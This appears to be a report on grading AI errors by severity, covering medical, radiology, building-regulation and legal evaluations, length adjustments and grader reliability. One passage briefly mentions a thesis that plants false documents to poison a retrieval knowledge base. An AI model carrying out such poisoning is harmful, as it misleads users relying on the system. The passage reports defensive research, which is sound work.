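The gap between small and large models may be exaggerated. The second judge often failed to grade small models' responses, leaving a single grade, which is more likely to be extreme than the average of two. But only a large distortion could explain a ninefold difference like the one between Gemma and Mistral.

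#### Sample size and scale

The −0.86 correlation is based on only about 35 responses from each of 15 models, graded by the three people. By Wang's formula, a slope of about 1 estimated from 35 responses has a 95% interval at least 0.7 wide, wider than the 0.55 range of all 15 models' slopes. Wang also selected the responses to cover five bands of severity. This changes the mix of mild and severe errors that the slope is meant to measure, unless the calculation corrects for it.

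Another weakness is that the ranking of models by slope depends on the nine-level scale. When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original, and merging them into five lowered the correlation to 0.16. Wang concludes that users must keep all nine levels, but the human rater in a pilot study could reliably distinguish only six. The ranking therefore appears to depend on distinctions that graders struggle to make. A developer with just two grades, minor and major, could not reproduce it.

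The model judges also graded too harshly. On 100 pilot responses, they gave 3.0 or above to every response that the human rater did, but only 22% of the responses they scored that high also got 3.0 or above from the human rater. The absolute numbers of severe errors are therefore probably several times too high. Comparisons between models are more reliable, but they can still be skewed because the rate of overly harsh grades varied from model to model.

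Severe errors are too rare to measure easily, so predicting them from minor ones would be useful. Wang tested this by fitting each model's slope on easy questions and using it to predict the number of errors of grade 3.0 or above on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. The predictions were somewhat better at ranking the models, with a correlation of 0.44 between predicted and actual counts. Evaluators therefore still have to count severe errors directly, on questions hard enough to produce them.

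Mild and serious errors also differ in kind. Among the 519 responses that people graded, 71% of the mildest errors were failures to recall a fact correctly and none were fabrications. Among the more serious errors, 14% were recall failures and 39% were fabrications. Part of this pattern comes from the scale itself, which defines its two highest grades as fabrications. If recall failures and fabrications have different causes, training may reduce one without reducing the other, and the gains for mild and serious errors will then differ.

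### Weighting questions by harm

Even when errors vary in severity, the weights may not change which system scores best. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) studied how many AI answers to questions about medical images a hospital could accept without human review. A confidence estimator scores each answer, and the hospital accepts the answers above a cutoff. The usable coverage is the largest share of answers the hospital could accept while keeping the error rate among them at or below a limit, such as 20%.

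In a side analysis, they sorted 41 types of question into low, moderate and high harm and gave them weights of 1, 3 and 9. The weights apply to questions answered correctly as well as incorrectly, just as *MAD-Fact*'s weighted precision also weights true claims. The weighted error rate is the wrong answers' share of the total weight. This is a weighted average of the error rates in the three harm groups, so the weights change the result only if those rates differ. The table compares two of the three test sets. The weighted error rates are calculated from the published accuracy figures, and coverage is for the best estimator on each set.

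| | SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on low-harm questions | 79% | 38% |
| Accuracy on moderate-harm questions | 59% | 45% |
| Accuracy on high-harm questions | 43% | 50% |
| Error rate, equal weights | 39% | 53% |
| Error rate, weights of 1, 3 and 9 | 46% | 51% |
| Usable coverage, equal weights | 35% | 11% |
| Usable coverage, weights of 1, 3 and 9 | 20% | 12% |

The weights changed the ranking of the confidence estimators only on SLAKE, where two adjacent estimators swapped places. But the weights cut usable coverage on SLAKE by 42% to 52%, depending on the estimator, and slightly raised it on GMAI-MMBench, where the models did best on the high-harm questions.

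On SLAKE, the error rate rises by only about a sixth, far less than coverage falls. To stay under the 20% limit, the hospital has to raise the cutoff and reject many answers to lower the error rate a little. High-harm questions also make up 15% of SLAKE but only 5% of what the best estimator accepts, so giving them extra weight increases the share of the work left to people. Harm weights may therefore affect a claim about how much work an AI model can do unsupervised much more than a claim about its error rate.

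These coverage figures are upper limits, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose each cutoff using the same answers they then scored. A language model drafted the harm groups and the researchers reviewed them, but no clinician validated them. The researchers compared ways of estimating confidence, so stable rankings here do not show that rankings of the answering models would be stable.

### A small effect on building regulations

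Yingyan He (2026) found an even smaller effect on error rates in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*. The thesis tests an AI system on 150 questions about UK building rules, weighted 3 for life safety, 2 for compliance and 1 for general matters. It calculates the weighted error rate the same way as the medical study.

Across the thesis's 97 test runs, the weights raised the error rate by an average of half a percentage point, or about 4% in relative terms. A 95% interval for the difference could be calculated for 95 of the runs, and it included zero in 87 of them. In the other eight, errors were disproportionately common on the more important questions.

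The weights could have raised the rate by at most about 17%. The 150 questions have a total weight of 386, or an average of 2.57. If every error fell on a life-safety question, which has the top weight of 3, the weighted rate would be 3 ÷ 2.57, or 1.17 times the ordinary one. The possible increase is small because most questions already have the top weight. At least 86 of the 150 must have it for the total to reach 386.

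The weights were also unreliable. A second, blind rating gave the same weight to only 91 of the 150 questions (kappa 0.23). Random mistakes in the weights pull a weighted result towards the unweighted one, because they give extra weight to questions that should not have it. The small effect of weighting could mean that errors were spread evenly across the questions, or that the weights were too noisy to show otherwise. The runs also included tests in which He planted false documents targeting questions throughout the set, and errors caused by such attacks would tend to be spread more evenly than a model's own mistakes.

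Both studies weight questions by topic, regardless of how wrong the answer is, so a slightly wrong width for a fire escape counts as much as a dangerously wrong one. They therefore show how the stakes of the questions affect the reported gain, but not how much the gain would change if they graded each error by severity.

### Weighting claims by what depends on them

An error can also matter because other conclusions rest on it. Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, built this idea into a measure for AI agents that answer scientific questions in several steps. They used biomedical papers to build a network of concepts and gave each claim a weight based on the concept it concerns:

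weight = 1 + log(1 + number of links to the concept)

A claim about a concept outside the network has a weight of 1. With natural logarithms, a claim about a concept with 100 links has a weight of about 5.6. A grading model gives each claim a penalty of 0 if the evidence supports it, 0.5 if nobody can verify it and 1 if the evidence refutes it. The score is the weighted average penalty, so a lower score is better.

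These weights changed the results much more than harm weights did in the other two studies. On questions derived from a set of pathology images, Grok-4.1-Fast had the second-lowest score of ten models without weights, at 0.163, and the highest with them, at 0.434. Llama-4-Scout's score hardly changed, going from 0.280 to 0.291, but its rank rose from seventh to second. The correlation between the unweighted and weighted rankings was only about 0.15 on these questions. It was about 0.62 on questions about proteins, though Grok-4.1-Fast dropped from second place to ninth.

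The size of these shifts partly reflects the method. By default, Feng and colleagues scored only the attempts that ended in a wrong answer, so each model's score covers a different set of questions. A model that answers most questions correctly is scored mainly on the ones it found hardest. Experts also did not check the grading model's verdicts on a large scale.

The number of links is also only a rough guide to how much depends on a claim. A link means that papers connect two concepts, but not necessarily that one conclusion relies on the other, and heavily studied concepts tend to have more links. The weight also applies to the whole concept, so a wrong discovery date for a well-known protein would count as much as a wrong account of what the protein does, even though far more reasoning depends on the protein's function.

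## How medicine grades errors

A claim's place in a network of concepts only indirectly indicates how much an error matters. Medicine has a more direct measure, harm to the patient, and hospitals were using it to grade medication errors before language models existed. In a test of an AI model, however, no patient is treated based on the answers, so graders have to judge the harm an error could have caused.

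### Harm that happened and harm that could have happened

In the United States, the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022) publishes an index of medication errors that dates back to at least 2001. Its nine categories range from a risk of error to death. The table shows how they might apply to a doctor who prescribes 8 grams of paracetamol a day.

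| Category | Outcome | Paracetamol example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | The prescribing software accepts any dose |
| B | The error did not reach the patient | The pharmacist notices the dose |
| C | It reached the patient but did no harm | The patient takes 8 grams for a day and feels fine |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it | Blood tests show a healthy liver |
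| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment | The liver recovers after treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that needed a hospital stay | The liver recovers after a week in hospital |
| G | Permanent harm | The liver never fully recovers |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive | The patient needs a ventilator |
| I | Death | The patient dies |

NCC MERP's note on the index (2022) sorts the nine categories into four groups: no error (A), error without harm (B to D), harm (E to H) and death (I).

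The same prescribing error could end in any category from B to I, depending on whether the pharmacist catches it, the patient's liver function and how long the patient takes the drug. That suits a hospital that wants to track injuries, but it would not help anyone compare two models, because no error in a test reaches a patient and every one would fall into category B.

Evaluators grade potential harm, usually by asking what could happen if nobody caught the error, so that the grade does not depend on luck. The drawback is that an error most pharmacists would catch can get the same grade as one they usually miss.

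The index also covers omissions. Under its wording for category B, an error of omission does reach the patient, so a forgotten antibiotic dose is graded category C or higher.

### Hallucinations and omissions in clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) graded potential harm in notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of medical consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 transcripts. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

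A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. A clinically relevant sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if the note left it out. An error of either kind was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and "minor" otherwise.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
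| Errors of any size | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (0.65%) | 286 (0.58%) |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 17% |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The omission rate is more than twice the hallucination rate when all errors count, but slightly lower when only major errors count, a difference small enough to be chance. The two rates also have different denominators, and much of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in a note. Per note, omissions are nine times as common as hallucinations among all errors and about three times as common among major ones.

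Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true per error, but the notes contain, on average, three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites the 1.47% hallucination rate and the 3.45% omission rate as if both came from the same 13,000 note sentences, which understates how common omissions were.

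The pooled rates don't describe any one system either. One failed experiment, in which the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 hallucinations. In another, doctors wrote the notes themselves, with slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model.

Few researchers grade summaries this way. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the potential harm from errors. Hallucination rates in the literature ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%.

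#### Did better prompts fix major and minor errors equally?

Asgari and colleagues published error counts for several pairs of experiments. For experiment 8, they changed the writing style used in experiment 3 and told the model to record important negative findings, such as the absence of fever. Experiment 11 added rules on headings and style to experiment 6. Experiment 5 failed.

| Experiments | Major omissions | Minor omissions | All omissions |
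|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 8 | 24 to 10 (down 58%) | 114 to 74 (down 35%) | 138 to 84 (down 39%) |
| 6 to 11 | 61 to 0 (down 100%) | 130 to 54 (down 58%) | 191 to 54 (down 72%) |
| 3 to 5 | 24 to 47 (up 96%) | 114 to 188 (up 65%) | 138 to 235 (up 70%) |

Major omissions changed more than minor ones every time, including when the notes got worse. A developer that counted only major omissions would report a 58% gain for the first change, while one that counted all omissions would report 39%. The gap between major and minor omissions in the first row could be chance, because there were so few major ones, but the gap in the second row is too large to be chance.

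Hallucinations were too rare to compare in this way. Major ones fell from 4 to 1 between experiments 3 and 8, which Asgari and colleagues report as a 75% reduction. Between experiments 6 and 11, the total number of hallucinations fell from 4 to 3, and two of the three in experiment 11 were major.

The gains may also be smaller on new consultations, because the researchers measured them on the same transcripts they used to refine the prompts. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product used the prompts.

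They also rated the risk of major errors with a method from medical-device safety, which combines the likelihood of an error with its worst consequence. On that scale, one death is "major" and several deaths are "catastrophic". The number of patients harmed matters especially for AI models, because one model can repeat the same mistake to many people.

### How strict the reviewer is

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and got 565 notes. AI models proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, with a third to break ties, and 618 survived. By this standard, 31% of notes contained at least one error.

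Two clinicians reviewed a total of 33 surviving errors and upheld 32. But they also judged the rejected candidates in their samples to be genuine errors, so the 31% found under the strict standard leaves out real mistakes.

Fox and colleagues then repeated the review on about a fifth of the notes with a more lenient instruction, keeping the model and the evidence the same. The reviewer accepted 79.0% of candidates, up from 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A developer that switched from the most lenient standard to the strictest between two releases could report a 71% relative reduction in notes with errors, even if the notes had not changed.

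The standard may also affect which kind of error looks most common. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this study, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. The gap nearly disappeared when Fox and colleagues counted the notes that contained omissions instead of counting individual errors. They found omissions in 15% of notes, compared with the 18% reported by doctors who checked their own AI-drafted notes in an earlier pilot.

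### Automated graders miss omissions

When a model does the grading, a low count of omissions may not mean that omissions are rare. In a second study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error. They measured how often a judging model scored the flawed note lower than the clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

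The proposed explanation for missed omissions is that they leave no text for the judge to check. Rewording the question or taking several votes did not solve the problem. It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method still caught only 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones.

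Doctors may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* argues that doctors are probably less likely to notice missing information than visible mistakes, but the experiment is better evidence than that argument. Still, doctors who know they are in a study may read more carefully than they do at the end of a shift.

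An automated grader of this kind could therefore score a model as improved when it has merely replaced false statements with omissions, because the grader would detect many of the false statements but few of the omissions.

### Doing nothing as a benchmark

Unlike an omission from a clinical note, which the doctor has already heard, an omission from medical advice may be something nobody has thought of. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI models on 100 cases adapted from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. It also included ten variants of each case, which changed details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

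Each case came with a list of actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians independently rated each of the 4,249 actions across the cases from 1 to 9, and their ratings determined the type and severity of each error.

| Rating | Should the doctor do it? | Error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | Yes | Leaving it out | Severe, moderate or mild |
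| 4 to 6 | Unclear | None | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | No | Recommending it | Mild, moderate or severe |

The scale treats leaving out a needed action as seriously as recommending a harmful one. For a simple urinary infection, a response can lose marks for prescribing opioids or for failing to order a urine test.

The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. That adviser could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models, but would have no errors if only false claims were counted.

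The 80% figure probably overstates how often the models lacked the necessary knowledge. The automated grader often counted an action as missing when the response implied it without stating it. Many of the missing actions were also counselling or follow-up, which models and doctors may not think the question calls for. Rewarding long answers does not explain the models' ranking, because a penalty for answers longer than the experts' left it almost unchanged.

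#### What the doctors agreed on

Wu and colleagues report that the physicians agreed on 95.5% of the actions that were clearly right or wrong. Three ratings counted as agreement if they were no more than two points apart, so ratings of 7, 8 and 9 counted even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The figure shows that the physicians agreed on what to do, but it is much weaker evidence that they agreed on how harmful it would be not to do it.

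The researchers acknowledge that judgements of severe harm are noisy. They counted an error as severe only if all three physicians did, and otherwise moved it down a grade. Even if each physician independently had an 80% chance of calling an error severe, all three would do so only 51% of the time.

Wu and colleagues gave mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24 in their overall score. These weights are steeper than the 1, 3 and 9 in the medical-image study. They chose them because small changes to these values had little effect on the ranking of the models. The score is therefore useful for ranking models, but it does not show that one severe error does as much harm as 24 mild ones.

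The physicians had already set the severity of every action, so the automated grader only had to decide whether a response included that action. On that task its kappa with the physicians was 0.80, about the same as the physicians' 0.78 with one another. Models do much worse when they have to set the standard themselves. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of models to rate the harm in medical answers, cites a study in which models' absolute scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.04.

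A written rubric seems to help models agree on how important a clinical detail is. In Fox and colleagues' omission study, two models that graded details without a rubric had a kappa of 0.18, while two different models that used one had a kappa of 0.66. The second pair also graded more details, so the rubric may not account for the whole difference.

Good advice can prevent harm only if the reader follows it. When Wu and colleagues gave 101 doctors cases to solve, access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but the doctors often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had made. Grading the doctors' plans comes closer to measuring real harm than grading the model's advice alone, but it does not measure what happened to patients.

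### Significant and insignificant errors in radiology

Developers of AI systems that write radiology reports usually test them by comparing each report with a radiologist's report on the same scan. A report can closely match the radiologist's wording and still be unsafe. In an example from *ReEvalMed* (2025), a report gives a tumour's size as 4 cm instead of 8 cm, a one-digit change that could lead to the wrong treatment. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) points out that a single overall score may penalize such an error no more than a harmless one.

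GREEN, a metric with a language model as the grader, counts clinically significant and insignificant errors separately. The errors fall into six types, including invented findings, missing findings and wrong locations. The prompt, which *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reproduces, does not define "clinically significant". It also instructs the grader to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports, which is hard to reconcile with counting missing and invented findings.

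The grader in *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) splits both reports into single findings, matches them, and puts each finding in one of four tiers according to how urgently someone needs to act on it: critical, urgent, notable or routine. An error is significant if it concerns a finding in any of the top three tiers.

An error's tier depends on why the patient had the scan. Leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error if a doctor ordered the scan to look for a blood clot in the lungs, but a routine one if nobody suspected a clot. The safety of a drug dose also depends on the patient. A maximum of 4 grams of paracetamol a day is correct for a healthy adult but can be too much for someone with liver disease, so a claim that passes a fact-check can still be dangerous advice for the person who asked.

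#### How far radiologists agree

To test their metric, Corbière and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 insert up to seven errors, all meant to be significant, into each of 300 CT reports. Each report was read by two radiologists from a group of four, who didn't know which errors the model had inserted. The radiologists recorded 1,582 errors but rated only 29% significant.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders rank the same reports. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The radiologists' tau was 0.69 for the total number of errors but only 0.40 for significant errors, so they disagreed more about which reports were worse when they counted only significant errors. Differences in strictness alone can't explain this, because a uniformly strict grader would still rank the reports in the same order.

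RadMatch's agreement with the radiologists on significant errors was 0.45, which matched the radiologists' low agreement with each other. On an older set of chest X-ray reports, where the experts agreed much more closely (0.81), RadMatch reached 0.79 and GREEN 0.63. Three radiologists also checked RadMatch's individual decisions. They confirmed 94% of the errors it had counted but downgraded 25 of the 100 it had rated significant.

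Radiologists also disagree when they give a whole report a single grade. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists assigned AI-generated chest X-ray reports to risk categories and agreed on only 55% of them (kappa 0.30).

Even with this much disagreement, an average over thousands of reports can still be useful if the same graders assess both models. But a small reduction in "significant errors" is hard to trust, especially if the developer used one grader and published no agreement figures.

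#### A report written without looking at the scan

Corbière and colleagues also compared AI models with a fixed template that describes every scan as normal. The template misses every abnormality, yet it made fewer significant errors than most CT models. In 38 of 41 tests, each of one model on one set of CT scans, the model did significantly worse than the template.

This looks like the reverse of the NOHARM result, where doing nothing was worse than using any of the models. One reason is that the CT models correctly reported at most 38% of the significant findings and added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported ones per report. The count also gives every significant error the same weight, so an invented polyp cancels out a correctly reported blood clot. If critical findings counted for more, some of the models might beat the template.

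### HealthBench and the length of an answer

OpenAI's HealthBench scores the whole answer instead of counting its errors. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians. Each criterion carries points. In one conversation from *HealthBench*, explaining why the patient needs insulin is worth 5. Criteria for things a response should do have positive points, and criteria for things it should not do have negative ones. A grading model decides which criteria the response meets, and then:

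score = (sum of the points for all criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

For the paracetamol question, physicians might give 8 points for the correct maximum dose, 6 for a warning that cold remedies can contain the same drug, 4 for advice about liver disease, and −10 for stating a dangerous dose. The positive points add up to 18.

| Response | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dose and both warnings | 18 | 100% |
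| No dose, both warnings | 10 | 56% |
| Correct dose, no warnings | 8 | 44% |
| Dangerous dose, both warnings | 0 | 0% |

Leaving out the dose lowers the score by 8 points, and getting it dangerously wrong lowers it by 18. As with weighted precision, however, good material can make up for a dangerous error.

Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria. OpenAI therefore adjusts the score for length:

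adjusted score = score − penalty × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

The penalty on HealthBench is 2.99 points on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI estimated it by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. The table shows scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Unadjusted score | Average characters | Adjusted score |
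|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the adjusted score rose by 1.8 points while the unadjusted score fell by 1.5, so whether the newer model scores higher on this test depends on the adjustment. The adjustment also accounted for most of the reported gain when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) reports a rise of 3.6 points on HealthBench, but the unadjusted rise was 1.2.

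Some adjustment is reasonable, since a developer could otherwise raise its score by making its model write more. But this adjustment gives a 1,000-character answer about 6 extra points even if the answer is short because it leaves out a warning. The length penalty in NOHARM avoids this by applying only to answers longer than the experts' answers. OpenAI also does not report how many points each model lost for missing content and how many for harmful content, so readers cannot tell which lowered the unadjusted score.

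OpenAI now considers HealthBench close to the limit of what it can measure and recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the score on the newer test rose both with the adjustment (from 51.8 to 64.7) and without it (from 57.2 to 68.2). Neither test gives an error rate, and OpenAI counts factual errors in medical answers separately, as part of its high-stakes prompts.

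## How law grades errors

Medical graders judge an error by the harm it could do to a patient. When a court filing cites an invented case, the judge usually asks whether the lawyer checked the citation, and can punish the lawyer even if the citation didn't affect the outcome. Researchers who test legal AI tools mostly classify errors by type rather than severity.

### Kinds of legal error

Lawyers support their claims with authorities, such as statutes, court rules and earlier decisions. An AI tool can get an authority wrong in several ways. Most of the examples in this table come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford and Yale study of legal research tools.

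| Kind of error | Example | How a lawyer would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | A tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist | Look it up |
| Real case, wrong holding | A tool gave the opposite of what the US Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States* | Read the decision |
| Overruled authority | A tool treated a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited the very decision that overturned it | Check what later courts did |
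| Wrong date or page | A citation gives the year as 1955 instead of 1956 | Compare it with the court's record |
| Incomplete answer | A tool states the law correctly but cites nothing, or declines to answer | Do the research again |

A holding is what a court decided, as opposed to the arguments it describes on the way. Misstating a holding can reverse the advice a client receives, whereas a wrong page number usually delays the reader by a few minutes.

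A search for an invented case's name finds nothing, so the error that looks worst is also the easiest to catch. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of the study, argues that citing a real source for a claim it does not support may be "even more pernicious" because the source looks trustworthy. That is plausible, but the researchers did not test how often lawyers catch each kind of error.

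The kinds of error also overlap. One tool reported that Missouri had made unauthorized camping on state land a crime, and cited a case in which the state's supreme court had struck that law down. The tool left out only the ruling, but that omission made the answer wrong.

Whether a legal claim is true can also depend on where and when someone makes it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes judging whether an authority supports a claim given the jurisdiction, date and stage of the case, so a sentence that is correct in Ohio may count as an error in Texas.

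### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial tools that search a legal database before they answer: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research from Thomson Reuters. They also tested GPT-4 without search. They registered their questions with an outside organization before testing, to guard against choosing the ones the tools got wrong.

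Eighty of the questions covered general legal research, 70 depended on a particular court or a recent change in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as the year of a decision.

Each response received a label for correctness: correct, incorrect or refusal. Correct responses received a second label for groundedness. A response was grounded if its sources supported its key claims, misgrounded if a cited source did not, and ungrounded if key claims had no citation. The labels combine into three results:

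- hallucinated = incorrect or misgrounded
- incomplete = refusal or ungrounded
- accurate = correct and grounded

A further grader, working alone on 48 responses, chose the same result 85% of the time (kappa 0.77).

Stanford HAI reports hallucination rates of more than 17% for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and more than 34% for Westlaw. The rates calculated from the counts that Magesh and colleagues published in 2025 are slightly lower, at 16.8% and 32.7%. The table uses those counts to show how the rates change when incomplete answers are treated differently.

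| | GPT-4 | Lexis+ AI | Ask Practical Law AI | Westlaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 87 | 34 | 34 | 66 |
| Incomplete answers | 17 | 37 | 128 | 51 |
| Accurate answers | 98 | 131 | 40 | 85 |
| Hallucination rate, all questions | 43% | 17% | 17% | 33% |
| Hallucination rate without incomplete answers | 47% | 21% | 46% | 44% |
| Hallucinated or incomplete | 51% | 35% | 80% | 58% |

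Ask Practical Law AI has the same error rate as Lexis+ AI on the first measure and more than twice the rate on the other two. Westlaw's error rate is 24% lower, 7% lower or 12.5% higher than GPT-4's, depending on the measure. Even the first comparison may overstate the legal tools' advantage, because GPT-4 had no database and the researchers told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary".

#### Unsupported citations and small slips

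If misgrounded answers did not count as hallucinations, all the rates would fall or stay the same. The size of the change is unclear because the published counts combine misgrounded answers with incorrect ones.

LexisNexis used a much narrower definition when it advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues point out that the claim is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also meet that definition. The failure rate for Lexis+ AI might be close to zero under that definition, but it is 35% for the same 202 responses if incomplete answers also count as failures.

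The study also has no severity threshold. Its grading rules count any false statement, "whether material to the response or not", and treat a citation with the year off by one as incorrect. The 30 simple factual questions did not inflate the rates for Lexis+ AI or Westlaw. Removing them raises those rates from 17% to 19% and from 33% to 35%, respectively, and lowers GPT-4's from 43% to 41%. Minor slips inside longer answers still count, though, and nobody has graded those separately.

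The choice of questions matters more. On 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright law, Westlaw hallucinated nine times and GPT-4 once. On 20 questions about how one Supreme Court decision treated another, Westlaw hallucinated five times and GPT-4 sixteen times, but Westlaw answered only two accurately and gave incomplete answers to the other thirteen.

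Westlaw's answers were also longer, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Excluding refusals, they averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI wrote answers as long as Westlaw's and its error rate per word stayed the same, the share of its complete answers with a hallucination would rise from 21% to about 31%. By this rough estimate, length explains a little under half of the gap between the two tools.

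### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported critics' objection that the researchers had tested the wrong Thomson Reuters product. The company said Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* quoted the company as calling AI-Assisted Research "the right tool for this work". Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to that tool.

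The company then gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, and they added it to the study within weeks. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported results that partly supported the objection. AI-Assisted Research gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to an article reposted by Practice Source. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and did not claim to estimate the error rate in everyday use. The company's figure also depends on what it counted as accurate. LexisNexis told Law360's Steven Lerner that its internal research had also found a lower hallucination rate.

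LexisNexis nevertheless used the first version. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, it announced that its tool gave accurate responses more than three times as often as the Thomson Reuters product. That was true, but each tool had hallucinated on 17% of the questions.

### Newer tests

In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave the hallucination rate of legal research systems as 17% to 33%. Those figures describe products from spring 2024, which vendors have since updated.

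*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested eight systems that search legal texts before answering, on European data protection law in English and a national civil law in French. The share of responses with a hallucination ranged from under 10% to nearly half. Questions with a false premise caused many errors, but the tools in the Stanford test were most accurate on such questions. The two studies used different systems, laws and questions, so comparing them cannot show whether legal tools have improved. The newer study reports results for both individual claims and whole responses, which the Stanford study did not.

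Other recent work sorts errors more finely. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), which tests AI agents on legal tasks with several steps, defines seven categories and 27 subclasses of error, developed with practising lawyers. These cover both what an agent says about the law and how it reaches that answer. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) checks individual claims, on the grounds that even a subtle misstatement of a holding can change a legal analysis. HalluHard, the test of hallucinations over several turns, also includes legal questions.

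There seems to be no accepted numerical severity scale for legal AI errors. Magesh and colleagues come close to a ranking when they tell graders to treat misgrounding as "the most serious offense" if a response is both misgrounded and ungrounded, but they assign it no numerical weight. The study of building regulations used weights of 1 to 3 for questions, not errors.

A scale would also be hard to agree on. *The Ground Truth about Legal Hallucinations* argues that many legal tasks, such as drafting a contract, have no single accepted answer. If graders cannot agree that a statement is wrong, they are unlikely to agree on how serious the error is.

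### The duties of candour and reasonable inquiry

Courts already judge false citations by the duties lawyers owe to the court. Most US jurisdictions have adopted a version of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court and requires them to correct any material false statement they have made. They must also disclose binding authority that hurts their client if the other side has not, so omitting a case can be a breach, as can inventing one.

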